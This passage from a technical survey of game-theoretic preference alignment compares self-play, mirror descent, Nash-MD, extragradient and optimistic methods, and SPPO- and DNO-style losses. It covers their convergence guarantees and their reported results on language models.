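A smaller η reduces the last term but requires more rounds. If training starts from a uniform policy over n responses, the KL divergence is at most log n, and the best choice of η limits exploitability to √(log n / 2T). With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, about 58,000 updates would bring exploitability below 0.1. If training starts from the reference policy instead, 500 updates with η = 0.4 are enough to ensure that no policy within a KL divergence of 10 from the reference wins more than 60% of the time.

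These figures are for a learner given the exact win rate of every response. Swamy and colleagues also prove a version for a learner that gets only one comparison per round. This learner divides each comparison's result by the probability of having sampled the response, which makes its estimates correct on average but noisier.

### Going around in circles

In the A-B-C example, A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with 0.7, and C beats A with 0.6. The policy starts with equal probabilities, and η = 1. A's win rate against this policy is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.567, and B and C each have 0.467. The exponentials of these win rates are 1.762 for A and 1.595 for B and C, so after rescaling, A has probability 0.356 and the others have 0.322 each. The table continues the calculation, and each average in it includes the starting policy.

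| Updates | Current policy (A, B, C) | Exploitability | Average policy (A, B, C) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.356, 0.322, 0.322 | 0.064 | 0.345, 0.328, 0.328 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.379, 0.308, 0.313 | 0.061 | 0.356, 0.321, 0.323 | 0.064 |
| 15 | 0.558, 0.099, 0.344 | 0.036 | 0.477, 0.213, 0.310 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 0.368, 0.042, 0.590 | 0.028 | 0.476, 0.137, 0.387 | 0.020 |
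| 45 | 0.171, 0.098, 0.731 | 0.095 | 0.403, 0.113, 0.485 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 0.157, 0.355, 0.488 | 0.058 | 0.339, 0.139, 0.522 | 0.006 |
| 70 | 0.349, 0.380, 0.271 | 0.087 | 0.326, 0.176, 0.499 | 0.003 |

The equilibrium puts probability 0.333 on A, 0.167 on B and 0.500 on C. A gains at first because it beats B easily. Once A is common, C does well against the policy, and once C is common, B does. After about 70 updates the policy has gone around the equilibrium once and is easier to exploit than when it started, but its average over those updates is almost exactly the equilibrium.

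The average settles because the errors cancel over a loop. In this example, each update changes log [π(A)/π(C)] by 0.6 × (π(B) − 1/6). When the policy returns to roughly the same ratio of A to C, these changes have summed to about zero, so B's average probability over the loop was about 1/6.

The KL formula also shows why the policy itself doesn't converge. Let π⋆ be an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability, as this one does. Every response then ties with π⋆, so P(π⋆ ≻ πₜ) is ½, while log Zₜ is at least η/2. The divergence KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ) therefore never decreases, and it rises whenever some responses have higher win rates than others. In the table it grows from 0.087 to 0.153. If the updates continue, it grows without limit, so the probability of at least one response comes arbitrarily close to zero.

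A smaller step size slows the outward drift but doesn't reverse it. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a broad family of algorithms, including multiplicative weights, in the limit of infinitely small steps. They showed that when a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point and never converges. For steps of ordinary size, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) proved in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* that two players can start arbitrarily close to equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors and later each play one move almost exclusively for a long time.

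With a fixed step size η, the general theory guarantees only that the average ends up within a distance proportional to η of equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved exact convergence for gradient descent, but only in games where each player has two strategies.

With larger steps, the policy jumps instead of circling. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) simulated three responses that beat one another in a cycle, with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplicative weights moved away from the equilibrium, while iterative DPO swung between policies that each gave a single response almost every time. Each round of DPO put nearly all the probability on one response, and the next round's comparisons favored the response that beats it.

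### Why averaging is awkward

The guarantee covers the average policy, which is hard to use when the policy is a neural network. To sample from it, a developer would pick one of the T past models at random for each prompt and let that model write the whole response, so all T models must be available. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 past versions would take about 14 terabytes. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite these storage and inference requirements as a reason to look for methods whose final policy converges.

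Averaging the models' weights would produce a single network, but its policy would not be the average of the models' policies because, as Munos and colleagues point out, a policy is not a linear function of its parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and answers A with probability σ(θ). It answers A 50% of the time at θ = 0 and 98% of the time at θ = 4, an average of 74%. At the average parameter, θ = 2, it answers A 88% of the time. A developer could instead train a new model to imitate samples from the mixture, but that adds another training stage and another source of error.

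In practice, developers usually skip the averaging and return a single policy, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover. The theoretical version of SPO returns the mixture of all policies, while the practical version returns the single policy that did best on validation data. The general self-play procedure in *RSPO* (2025) returns the last policy.

### A reward that changes with the policy

Swamy and colleagues also describe the update as ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual reward:

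rₜ(x, y) = P(y ≻ πₜ | x)

This reward is the response's win rate against the current policy, so it changes as the policy does. In the example, C's reward is 0.467 at the start, but it would be 0.6 if the policy always answered A. The policy should therefore take only a small step before the rewards are recalculated.

SPO can use any policy gradient method, including PPO, because it only replaces the source of the reward. For a language model, each step works as follows:

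1. Sample k responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Ask the preference oracle to compare every pair.
3. Reward each response with its average probability of beating the other k − 1.
4. Update the policy with these rewards.

With two sampled responses, each response's reward is the result of their single comparison. A policy gradient step only approximates the multiplicative-weights update, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of each win rate.

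Swamy and colleagues needed only one new attempt per step for their simulated robots, because they compared each attempt with a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100. A queue doesn't work for language models, since responses to different prompts can't be compared.

The average reward within each group is always one half, because every win for one response is a loss for another. The training reward therefore stays flat even while the policy improves, so a developer has to measure progress against a fixed opponent.

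If people supply the comparisons, querying them after every update is impractical, so the developer can freeze the policy, collect a batch of comparisons and then update. Swamy and colleagues note that the no-regret guarantee still holds if the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

### Fixed and refreshed reward models

Swamy and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF and DPO can miss the equilibrium. In their example, the reference policy gives X, Y and Z equal probability. X beats Y with probability 0.7, Y always beats Z, and Z always beats X. The equilibrium policy produces X and Y with probability 5/12 each and Z with probability 1/6.

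In their proof for RLHF, Swamy and colleagues assign the highest reward to Y and equal rewards to X and Z. Whatever the KL penalty, the resulting policy produces X and Z equally often, so it can't be the equilibrium. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs would instead give scores of about 0.42 for Y, 0 for Z and −0.42 for X. RLHF would then produce X least often, which strengthens the conclusion because X is one of the two most common responses at equilibrium. For DPO, they show that the uniform reference policy already has a lower loss than the equilibrium, so minimizing the loss can't produce the equilibrium.

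The theorem applies to a reward model that stays fixed. If the developer keeps refitting it to comparisons between fresh samples from the current policy, the procedure becomes much closer to SPO. The responses in the data now come from πₜ, so the fit reproduces each response's win rate against the current policy. When the scores are close together, σ is nearly a straight line with slope ¼, so

r(x, y) ≈ constant + 4 × P(y ≻ πₜ | x)

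At the start of the A-B-C example, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's or C's, so the approximation puts its score 0.40 higher, close to the 0.41 from the exact fit. Refreshing the reward model therefore gives nearly the same update as SPO with a step size four times as large. The update depends only on how each response does against the current policy, which scores can represent even though they can't represent the whole cycle.

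Swamy and colleagues suggest that RLHF or DPO could find the equilibrium on average in this way if the updates are frequent enough. They didn't achieve this in the simulated task where the reward-based method collapsed onto one option, even though they refit the reward model after every 16 policy updates. The method settled sooner when they refit less often, and training became unstable when they refit more often.

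### When one response is clearly best

Swamy and colleagues show that self-play can converge faster when preferences have no cycles. Suppose one response beats every other by a margin of at least m, and no two of the others differ by more than m. Then the exploitability of the average policy falls in proportion to 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of the usual 1/√T. After 10,000 updates, 1/T is 0.0001 and 1/√T is 0.01, before constants. The probability of every inferior response falls exponentially, so the last policy also converges and the developer doesn't need the average.

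The conditions can fail even when the ranking is consistent. For example, with Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and −1, the best response beats the second 73% of the time, but the second beats the third 88% of the time, so the result doesn't apply. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of options, which makes it useless for the full set of responses a language model can write.

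## Mirror descent toward the regularized equilibrium

Basic self-play leaves the developer with an average of many models, while the current model keeps circling. To make a single policy settle, Munos and colleagues change the game by charging each player for moving away from the reference policy μ:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π' ‖ μ)

The first player receives this payoff, and the second receives one minus it. Each player's payoff falls by the penalty for its own drift from μ and rises by the other player's penalty, so the game is still symmetric and the two payoffs still add up to one. As in reward-based training, the penalty keeps the policy where the oracle is likely to be accurate. Munos and colleagues add that developers may already know that μ is safe.

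### The equilibrium condition

Against a fixed opponent, the opponent's penalty is a constant. The player therefore faces the same problem as in reward-based training, with the win rate against the opponent in place of the reward, and the same exact solution applies. At equilibrium, both players use one policy, written ν here, which is the best reply to itself:

ν(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(P(y ≻ ν | x)/τ) / Z(x)

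ν appears on both sides of this equation, so we have to solve for it. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) identifies ν as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better moves more often but not exclusively.

A version of the minimax theorem guarantees that ν exists. Its uniqueness, which Munos and colleagues also prove, follows from the equation itself. Suppose ν and ν' both satisfy it for some prompt. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

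log ν(y) − log ν'(y) = [P(y ≻ ν) − P(y ≻ ν')]/τ + constant

Multiplying both sides by ν(y) − ν'(y) and summing over all responses turns the left side into KL(ν ‖ ν') + KL(ν' ‖ ν). On the right, the constant disappears, and the win rates add up to ½ − 1 + ½ = 0, because each policy ties with itself and the two policies' win rates against each other sum to one. The two KL divergences can add up to zero only if the policies are the same, so the regularized game has only one equilibrium. The original game can have more than one, as the earlier case of two tied responses showed.

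### What the penalty buys and costs

In the A-B-C example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a uniform reference policy gives these regularized equilibria:

| τ | A | B | C | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.064 |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.003 |
| 0 (original game) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0 |

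At τ = 1, the policy hardly moves from the reference. At τ = 0.1, it produces A most often, although C is the most common response in the original equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues, who developed COMAL, object that the regularized equilibrium no longer wins at least half the time against every policy. The loss has a limit, though. No policy π can gain by deviating from ν, so P_τ(π ≻ ν) is at most one half. Written out, this means

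P(π ≻ ν) ≤ ½ + τ [KL(π ‖ μ) − KL(ν ‖ μ)]

If a policy is closer to μ than ν is, it can't beat ν more than half the time. At τ = 0.01, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 from μ can beat ν at most 60% of the time.

### Nash-MD

To find ν, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, a form of mirror descent. Each round begins by pulling the current policy πₜ part of the way back to the reference policy. The result is a geometric mixture, which averages the log-probabilities of the two policies:

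mₜ(y) = πₜ(y)^(1 − ητ) μ(y)^(ητ) / Z

The algorithm then makes a multiplicative-weights update that starts from mₜ and also uses mₜ as the opponent:

πₜ₊₁(y) = mₜ(y) exp(η P(y ≻ mₜ)) / Z'

Equivalently, πₜ₊₁ maximizes η P(π ≻ mₜ) − KL(π ‖ mₜ). Suppose the policy in the A-B-C example produces A 10% of the time, B 10%, and C 80%, with η = 1 and τ = 0.1. Mixing the policy with the uniform reference lowers C's probability to 76.5%. The update then lowers it to 75.5% and raises B's to 13.2%, because B beats C.

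The convergence proof follows the KL divergence from ν to the policy through one round. For any policy π, the definition of the mixture gives

KL(π ‖ mₜ) = (1 − ητ) KL(π ‖ πₜ) + ητ KL(π ‖ μ) + log Z

Setting π = mₜ makes the left side zero, which shows that log Z is at most −ητ KL(mₜ ‖ μ). Setting π = ν then gives

KL(ν ‖ mₜ) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(ν ‖ πₜ) + ητ [KL(ν ‖ μ) − KL(mₜ ‖ μ)]

The update itself changes the divergence as it did in self-play, but with mₜ as the starting point:

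KL(ν ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(ν ‖ mₜ) + η [½ − P(ν ≻ mₜ)] + 2η²

When the two inequalities are combined, the terms in square brackets add up to η [½ − P_τ(ν ≻ mₜ)]. This can't be positive, because ν gets at least one half against any opponent in the regularized game. What remains is the one-step contraction:

KL(ν ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(ν ‖ πₜ) + 2η²

Each round removes a fraction ητ of the remaining divergence and adds an error of at most 2η². With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. The step size must therefore shrink, but not so fast that progress stops. Munos and colleagues choose ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 2)), which makes the contraction

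KL(ν ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ [t/(t + 2)] KL(ν ‖ πₜ) + 8/(τ²(t + 2)²)

By induction, after T updates,

KL(ν ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

This bound applies to the final policy, so the developer doesn't need to store or average earlier ones. It also doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. But it is loose at practical values of τ. A divergence of 0.02 ensures that two policies' win rates against any opponent differ by at most 0.1, and at τ = 0.1 the bound guarantees that divergence only after 40,000 updates. Part of the looseness comes from the 2η² term. Replacing it with η²/8, the tighter estimate used for multiplicative weights in the previous section, reduces the number of updates to 2,500.

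### Comparison with ordinary mirror descent

Online mirror descent, the standard method, can also be applied to the regularized game. It has the same penalty as Nash-MD but a different opponent:

| Method | Policy the update starts from | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, original game | πₜ | πₜ |
| Online mirror descent, regularized game | mₜ | πₜ |
| Nash-MD | mₜ | mₜ |

In logarithms, the two methods for the regularized game are

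- online mirror descent: log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ητ) log πₜ(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ πₜ) + constant
- Nash-MD: log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ητ) log πₜ(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ mₜ) + constant

In the proof, the win rate against mₜ combines with the penalty on mₜ to form the regularized payoff. If the opponent is πₜ instead, the terms don't combine this way, and the general theory of mirror descent guarantees only that the average policy converges, at a rate of 1/√T.

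However, Nash-MD's opponent isn't necessary for the last policy to converge. Liu and colleagues prove that, if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game satisfies

KL(ν ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^T KL(ν ‖ μ)

when training starts from μ. This is linear convergence, meaning that each update reduces the bound by a constant factor. At τ = 0.1, the bound on KL(ν ‖ π_T) falls to 0.02 after about 560 updates. The KL penalty, which pulls the policy inward as it circles, is therefore enough.

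Ordinary mirror descent also has the correct fixed point, ν, because its update reduces to the equilibrium condition for ν when πₜ stops changing. With a constant step size, Nash-MD's fixed point is instead the regularized best reply to mₜ, which generally isn't ν. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD converged quickly but didn't reach the equilibrium.

### The policy-gradient form

Neither update is practical as written, because each requires the win rate of every possible response. Munos and colleagues therefore approximate Nash-MD with a policy gradient algorithm, Nash-MD-PG. It samples y from the current policy and y' from the mixture, asks the preference model to compare them, and moves the weights in the direction

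∇ log π(y | x) × [P(y ≻ y' | x) − ½ − τ log (π(y | x)/μ(y | x))]

The probability of y rises if y is preferred by more than the penalty for drifting. Subtracting ½ doesn't change the average gradient, but it reduces the noise without an extra network.

On average, the Nash-MD-PG update is a gradient step on the regularized payoff against the mixture. Nash-MD fully maximizes its objective in every round, whereas Nash-MD-PG takes one small step, and only the size of that step keeps the new policy near the old one. Nash-MD-PG also replaces ητ, the weight of μ in the mixture, with a separate constant. The mixture is hard to sample from because its normalizer sums over all responses. Mixing the two models' probabilities one token at a time is feasible but gives a somewhat different distribution. The theorem covers none of these changes. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD-PG converged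 only when τ was large.

### Moving the reference

A small τ brings ν close to the original equilibrium but slows convergence. Magnetic preference optimization (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, and COMAL avoid this trade-off by solving a series of regularized games. Each game after the first uses the previous game's equilibrium as its reference policy. Both methods build on the conceptual prox method, which Arkadi Nemirovski described in 2004.

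The equilibrium condition shows why this works. Let π⋆ be an equilibrium of the original game. Then

KL(π⋆ ‖ ν) = KL(π⋆ ‖ μ) − [P(π⋆ ≻ ν) − ½]/τ − KL(ν ‖ μ)

The term in brackets can't be negative, because π⋆ wins at least half the time against any policy. Each new reference policy is therefore closer to π⋆ than the last, whatever the value of τ. In the A-B-C example with τ = 0.1, the divergence falls from 0.087 to 0.038, 0.019 and 0.010 over three rounds. Multiplicative weights moved away from the same equilibrium because it updated on win rates against the old policy, whereas the equilibrium condition uses win rates against the new one.

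For each regularized game, Wang and colleagues use magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference policy is a "magnet":

πₜ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes P(π ≻ πₜ) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ πₜ)

This is ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with step size η/(1 + ητ). Its last policy converges linearly if η is at most τ/L², where L measures how sharply the payoffs change with the policy. Liu and colleagues instead present COMAL as a meta-algorithm that can use many existing training methods for this step.

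Both papers prove that the sequence of reference policies converges to an equilibrium of the original game, and both extend the result to regularized games solved only approximately. Neither gives a rate for the whole sequence. COMAL's theorem also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This assumption is strong because a single response that loses to all the others violates it.

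In practice, it is hard to tell when training has reached a regularized equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues move the reference after a fixed number of iterations. The penalty then keeps the policy near a recent version of itself rather than near the starting model, so the policy can gradually drift far from the starting model, where the preference oracle may be less reliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that training remained stable in their experiments.

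### Looking one step ahead

Solving a whole game before each move is expensive. Extragradient methods, also known as mirror prox, approximate the same idea in two steps. EGPO first takes a trial step using win rates against the current policy. It then returns to the current policy and takes the real step using win rates against the trial policy:

- trial: log π̂ₜ(y) = (1 − ητ) log πₜ(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ πₜ) + constant
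- real: log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ητ) log πₜ(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ π̂ₜ) + constant

Zhou and colleagues prove that KL(ν ‖ π_T) shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per update. They also show that, with a uniform reference policy and a small enough τ, the last policy comes within any chosen distance of the original equilibrium. But their step size can't exceed 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and τ = 0.1, it takes about 14,000 updates to guarantee that the divergence halves.

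Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) remove this dependence on n in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*. Each update of their algorithm, Nash Mirror Prox, takes two magnetic steps from the current policy, the first against that policy and the second against the result of the first. This is the same update as EGPO once the step sizes are converted, so the improvement comes from the analysis. The divergence from ν shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2τ per update, so it halves in about four updates at τ = 0.1 and 35 at τ = 0.01. At the smaller τ, magnetic mirror descent would need about 6,900 updates at the rate the paper gives for it, although each requires only one set of win rates instead of two.

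Optimistic methods save the second set by reusing the previous round's win rates as a forecast. In the original game, with no reference policy, the update is

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp(η [2P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y ≻ πₜ₋₁)]) / Z

If a response's win rate has just fallen from 0.60 to 0.55, the update uses 0.50, as if the rate had fallen by the same amount again. This reduces overshooting as the policy circles the equilibrium.

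Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this update in optimistic Nash policy optimization (ONPO), introduced in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*. They prove that the average policy's exploitability falls in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary self-play. Their proof doesn't hold when the game includes the KL penalty, so they drop the penalty, arguing that small updates already keep the policy near the reference. But small updates only limit how far the policy moves each round, and many of them can add up to a large drift. They also return the last policy, which their theorem doesn't cover.

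*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same update under its older name, optimistic multiplicative weights. It shows that the last policy does converge to an equilibrium of the original game if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The convergence is linear after a burn-in period. Earlier work required the equilibrium to be unique, and its bounds grew exponentially with the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability. The new bounds are polynomial, but the one on the burn-in period still grows at least as fast as n⁸. Chen and colleagues believe this bound is not tight.

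The assumption about the equilibrium is also unrealistic for language models, which can produce endless bad responses that would have zero probability in any equilibrium. Some restriction is unavoidable, because Yang Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two moves.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) instead uses a mirror descent algorithm whose last policy converges at a rate that adapts to the structure of the preferences. The faster rate requires a step size based on a measure of that structure, and this measure may be hard to calculate exactly.

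### The guarantees side by side

In the table, T is the number of updates, n is the number of possible responses, and "regularized" and "original" indicate which game's equilibrium the method approaches. Rates for the regularized game describe the KL divergence from ν.

| Method | Target | What converges | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Average policy | 1/√T | None on preferences |
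| Nash-MD | Regularized | Last policy | 8/(τ²(T + 1)) | Step size 2/(τ(t + 2)) |
| Mirror descent | Regularized | Last policy | (1 − ητ/2)^T | η ≤ τ/(τ² + 0.5) |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Regularized | Last policy | (1 + ητ)^(−T) | η ≤ τ/L² |
| MPO | Original | Last policy | No finite-time rate | Reference moves to each new regularized equilibrium |
| COMAL | Original | Last policy | No finite-time rate | An equilibrium uses every response |
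| ONPO | Original | Average policy | 1/T | None on preferences |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last policy | Linear after burn-in | An equilibrium uses every response |
| EGPO | Regularized | Last policy | (1 − ητ)^T | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1) |
| EGPO | Original | Last policy | 1/T for fixed n, ignoring logarithms | Uniform reference, τ matched to the target accuracy |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Regularized | Last policy | (1 + 2τ)^(−T)/τ | Suitable fixed step size |

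### What the theorems leave out

All these rates assume that the learner knows the exact win rate of every response against its current opponent, but real training estimates win rates from a few samples. Zhou and colleagues are unusual in analyzing the estimation error. If each estimate has independent noise with variance of about σ², the convergence rate doesn't change, but the bound on the final divergence rises by 4σ² log(3n)/τ. With n = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses and τ = 0.1, keeping this term below 0.02 would take about 576,000 comparisons for every response in every update. The bound is surely pessimistic, but it gives no practical assurance.

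The theorems also treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each of a finite number of responses. A length limit makes the number finite, but a neural network can't change one response's probability without affecting others. The best policy a network can represent may therefore differ from the equilibrium in the theorems.

Most of the methods define the next policy as the exact solution of an optimization problem. Developers approximate that solution with a limited number of gradient steps on a loss, and the errors can accumulate from round to round. In simulated games, Chen and colleagues gave MPO and ONPO ten gradient steps per round, and neither converged, even after an extensive search for good settings. EGPO avoids this problem by taking a single gradient step on a suitable loss. That step exactly matches EGPO's theoretical update only if response pairs are sampled uniformly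 from all possible responses, most of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so their practical algorithm is also an approximation.

### Tests on language models

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on text summarization, but only to illustrate the method. They didn't tune each algorithm separately, and they caution that the results don't show that any method is superior.

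Zhou and colleagues later trained Gemma-2-2B models on safety-related prompts, using another model of the same size as both the preference oracle and the final judge. EGPO's two best checkpoints won about 77% of comparisons with the reference policy, while Nash-MD won 73%, MPO 70–72% and Nash-MD-PG 55%. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO only 51–53% of the time. The weak result for Nash-MD-PG suggests that an algorithm's implementation can matter more than the underlying theorem.

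MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but won 51–54% of their direct comparisons. This ordering is transitive, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference policy, although Zhou and colleagues call it non-transitive. The results conflict only with the stronger Bradley-Terry assumption, and the differences are small enough that noise could explain them.

COMAL and ONPO have had larger tests. Liu and colleagues used COMAL to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which won at least 60.2% of comparisons against every other method they tested, and Qwen2.5-7B, which won at least 56.8%. The judge was again the preference oracle used in training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has a separate judge, ONPO beat the best competing method's score by a relative 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues also report substantial improvements from MPO, and Tiapkin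 and colleagues describe Nash Mirror Prox as competitive. Chen and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test optimistic multiplicative weights on a language model.

All these tests compare each model with only a handful of others, so they don't measure exploitability.

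## Turning the update into a regression or contrastive loss

Self-play and mirror descent define the next policy exactly, but a developer still has to train a neural network to match it. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update gives

log [πₜ₊₁(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)] = η P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − log Zₜ(x)

The left-hand side is easy to compute for any candidate policy, because a language model can calculate the probability of any text. A few sampled responses are enough for a rough estimate of the win rate. The obstacle is the normalizing constant

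Zₜ(x) = Σ πₜ(y | x) exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

which sums over every possible response y.

Policy gradient methods don't need Zₜ, but Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Nash Optimization* that these methods require fresh samples from the policy throughout training, and that the policy, the baseline and the reward all change at once. With a loss based on the equation above, the developer can instead sample a large batch of responses, have the oracle compare them, and train on the results as an ordinary dataset before starting the next round.

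One way to turn the update into a regression or contrastive loss is to replace log Zₜ with a guess. The other is to subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another response to the same prompt, which cancels log Zₜ, as in DPO.

### Guessing the constant

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, guess that log Zₜ is η/2. Their method, SPPO (a different method from Swamy and colleagues' SPO), minimizes the average of

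( log [π(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)] − η [P̂(y ≻ πₜ | x) − ½] )²

over responses y from πₜ, where P̂ is the estimated win rate. A response that wins half its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. A response that wins more often should become more likely, and one that wins less often should become less likely.

To estimate the win rates, Wu and colleagues sample five responses to each prompt and compare every pair with PairRM. Each response's estimate is the average of its results against all five, counting ½ for the comparison with itself. They then train on only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, as in their DPO experiments.

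For small steps, η/2 is a good estimate of log Zₜ, which lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. But Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, where this range is too wide to be useful. They consider two extreme cases. If every preference is an independent coin flip, each response wins about half its comparisons and log Zₜ is close to η/2. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, log Zₜ approaches log [(e^η − 1)/η], which is 0.54 at η = 1 but 993 at η = 1,000, nearly twice η/2. They chose η/2 partly because irregular human preferences had motivated the method.

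At η = 1,000, the choice changes which responses gain probability. With a strict order, the exact update moves nearly all the probability to the very best responses, so even a response with a win rate of 0.9 loses probability. SPPO gives that response a target of 400, which means multiplying its probability by e⁴⁰⁰. This is usually impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. For example, a 200-token response whose tokens have an average probability of about one half has a probability of about e^(−139), which can grow by a factor of at most e¹³⁹.

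Training therefore stops far short of the targets, and the direction of the first steps matters more than where the loss reaches its minimum. When π is still close to πₜ, the log ratio is near zero, and a gradient step moves the weights in the direction

[P̂(y ≻ πₜ | x) − ½] ∇ log π(y | x)

This is a policy gradient step with the win rate as the reward and ½ as the baseline. Wu and colleagues make the same connection and argue that the constant need not be exact, because a baseline only reduces noise. Strictly, that holds only at the first step, while the samples still come from the policy being trained. It also requires training on all the sampled responses, because selecting the best and worst changes the average.

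Wu and colleagues also claim an advantage over DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. They cite a 2024 study by Pal and colleagues in which DPO lowered the losers' probabilities but barely changed the winners'. SPPO gives each response its own target, so it raises the winner's probability as well as lowering the loser's. But raising the winner's probability depends on the guess of η/2 for the constant. The constant for a strict order would give most winners negative targets.

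### Near-identical responses

SPPO uses the estimated win rates as they are, including the oracle's mistakes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often strongly prefers one of two responses that mean almost the same thing. Their remedy is to shrink the target when the two selected responses are similar:

P̂′(y ≻ πₜ | x) = ½ + (1 − S) [P̂(y ≻ πₜ | x) − ½]

S is the similarity between the winner and the loser, according to a separate embedding model, with negative values set to zero. If a response has an estimated win rate of 0.9 and S is 0.95, the new win rate is 0.52. At η = 1,000, the target log ratio falls from 400 to 20. S-SPPO also adds a penalty, with weight λ, when the policy's internal representations of the two responses are similar. In tests on Llama-3-8B, shrinking the targets accounted for about half of the improvement over SPPO.

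Chen and colleagues prove that the adjusted game is still constant-sum if the same formula is applied to each pairwise preference. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the two adjusted probabilities still add up to one. The adjusted game therefore has an equilibrium, but not necessarily the original one. In the A-B-C example, A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with 0.7 and C beats A with 0.6. If A and C have a similarity of 0.9, C's probability of beating A falls to 0.51, and B's share of the equilibrium falls from 17% to 2%. In the original game, C beats this new equilibrium 53.5% of the time. But the adjustment never reverses a preference, so a Condorcet winner remains one unless its similarity to some rival is exactly 1.

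The proof shrinks each comparison and then averages, but in practice Chen and colleagues average first and then shrink the response's win rate by the similarity of one selected pair, which generally gives a different result. They also prove that the second penalty raises exploitability by at most 2λM, where M is the largest size the penalty can have. Because they scale the representations to length one, M can be 1, and they set λ to 1. The bound is then 2, which is uninformative because exploitability can never exceed ½.

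Embedding models can also miss small differences that matter, such as a minus sign in a proof. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that missing such a difference can only weaken the training signal, not reverse it.

### Cancelling the constant

The other approach starts with two responses to the same prompt. Define the gap between them as

G(y, y') = log [π(y)/πₜ(y)] − log [π(y')/πₜ(y')]

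leaving out the prompt for brevity. Subtracting the update equation for y' from the one for y removes log Zₜ, so the next policy must satisfy

G(y, y') = η [P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y' ≻ πₜ)]

Working with differences loses no information. The differences fix the ratio between any two probabilities, and since the probabilities must add up to one, only one policy satisfies the equation for every pair.

The simplest loss is the squared difference between the two sides. REBEL, a 2024 method that regresses on relative rewards, uses this loss when the reward is a win rate. Wu and colleagues describe the result as similar to SPPO, except that the constant cancels.

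Direct Nash optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, uses cross-entropy instead. It turns both sides into probabilities with the logistic function σ. Writing D for the difference in win rates, P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y' ≻ πₜ), the loss is

−σ(D) log σ(G/η) − σ(−D) log σ(−G/η)

This is smallest when σ(G/η) = σ(D), which gives G = ηD, as required. In effect, DNO treats the win rates against the current policy as Bradley-Terry scores for one round, then recalculates them for the next.

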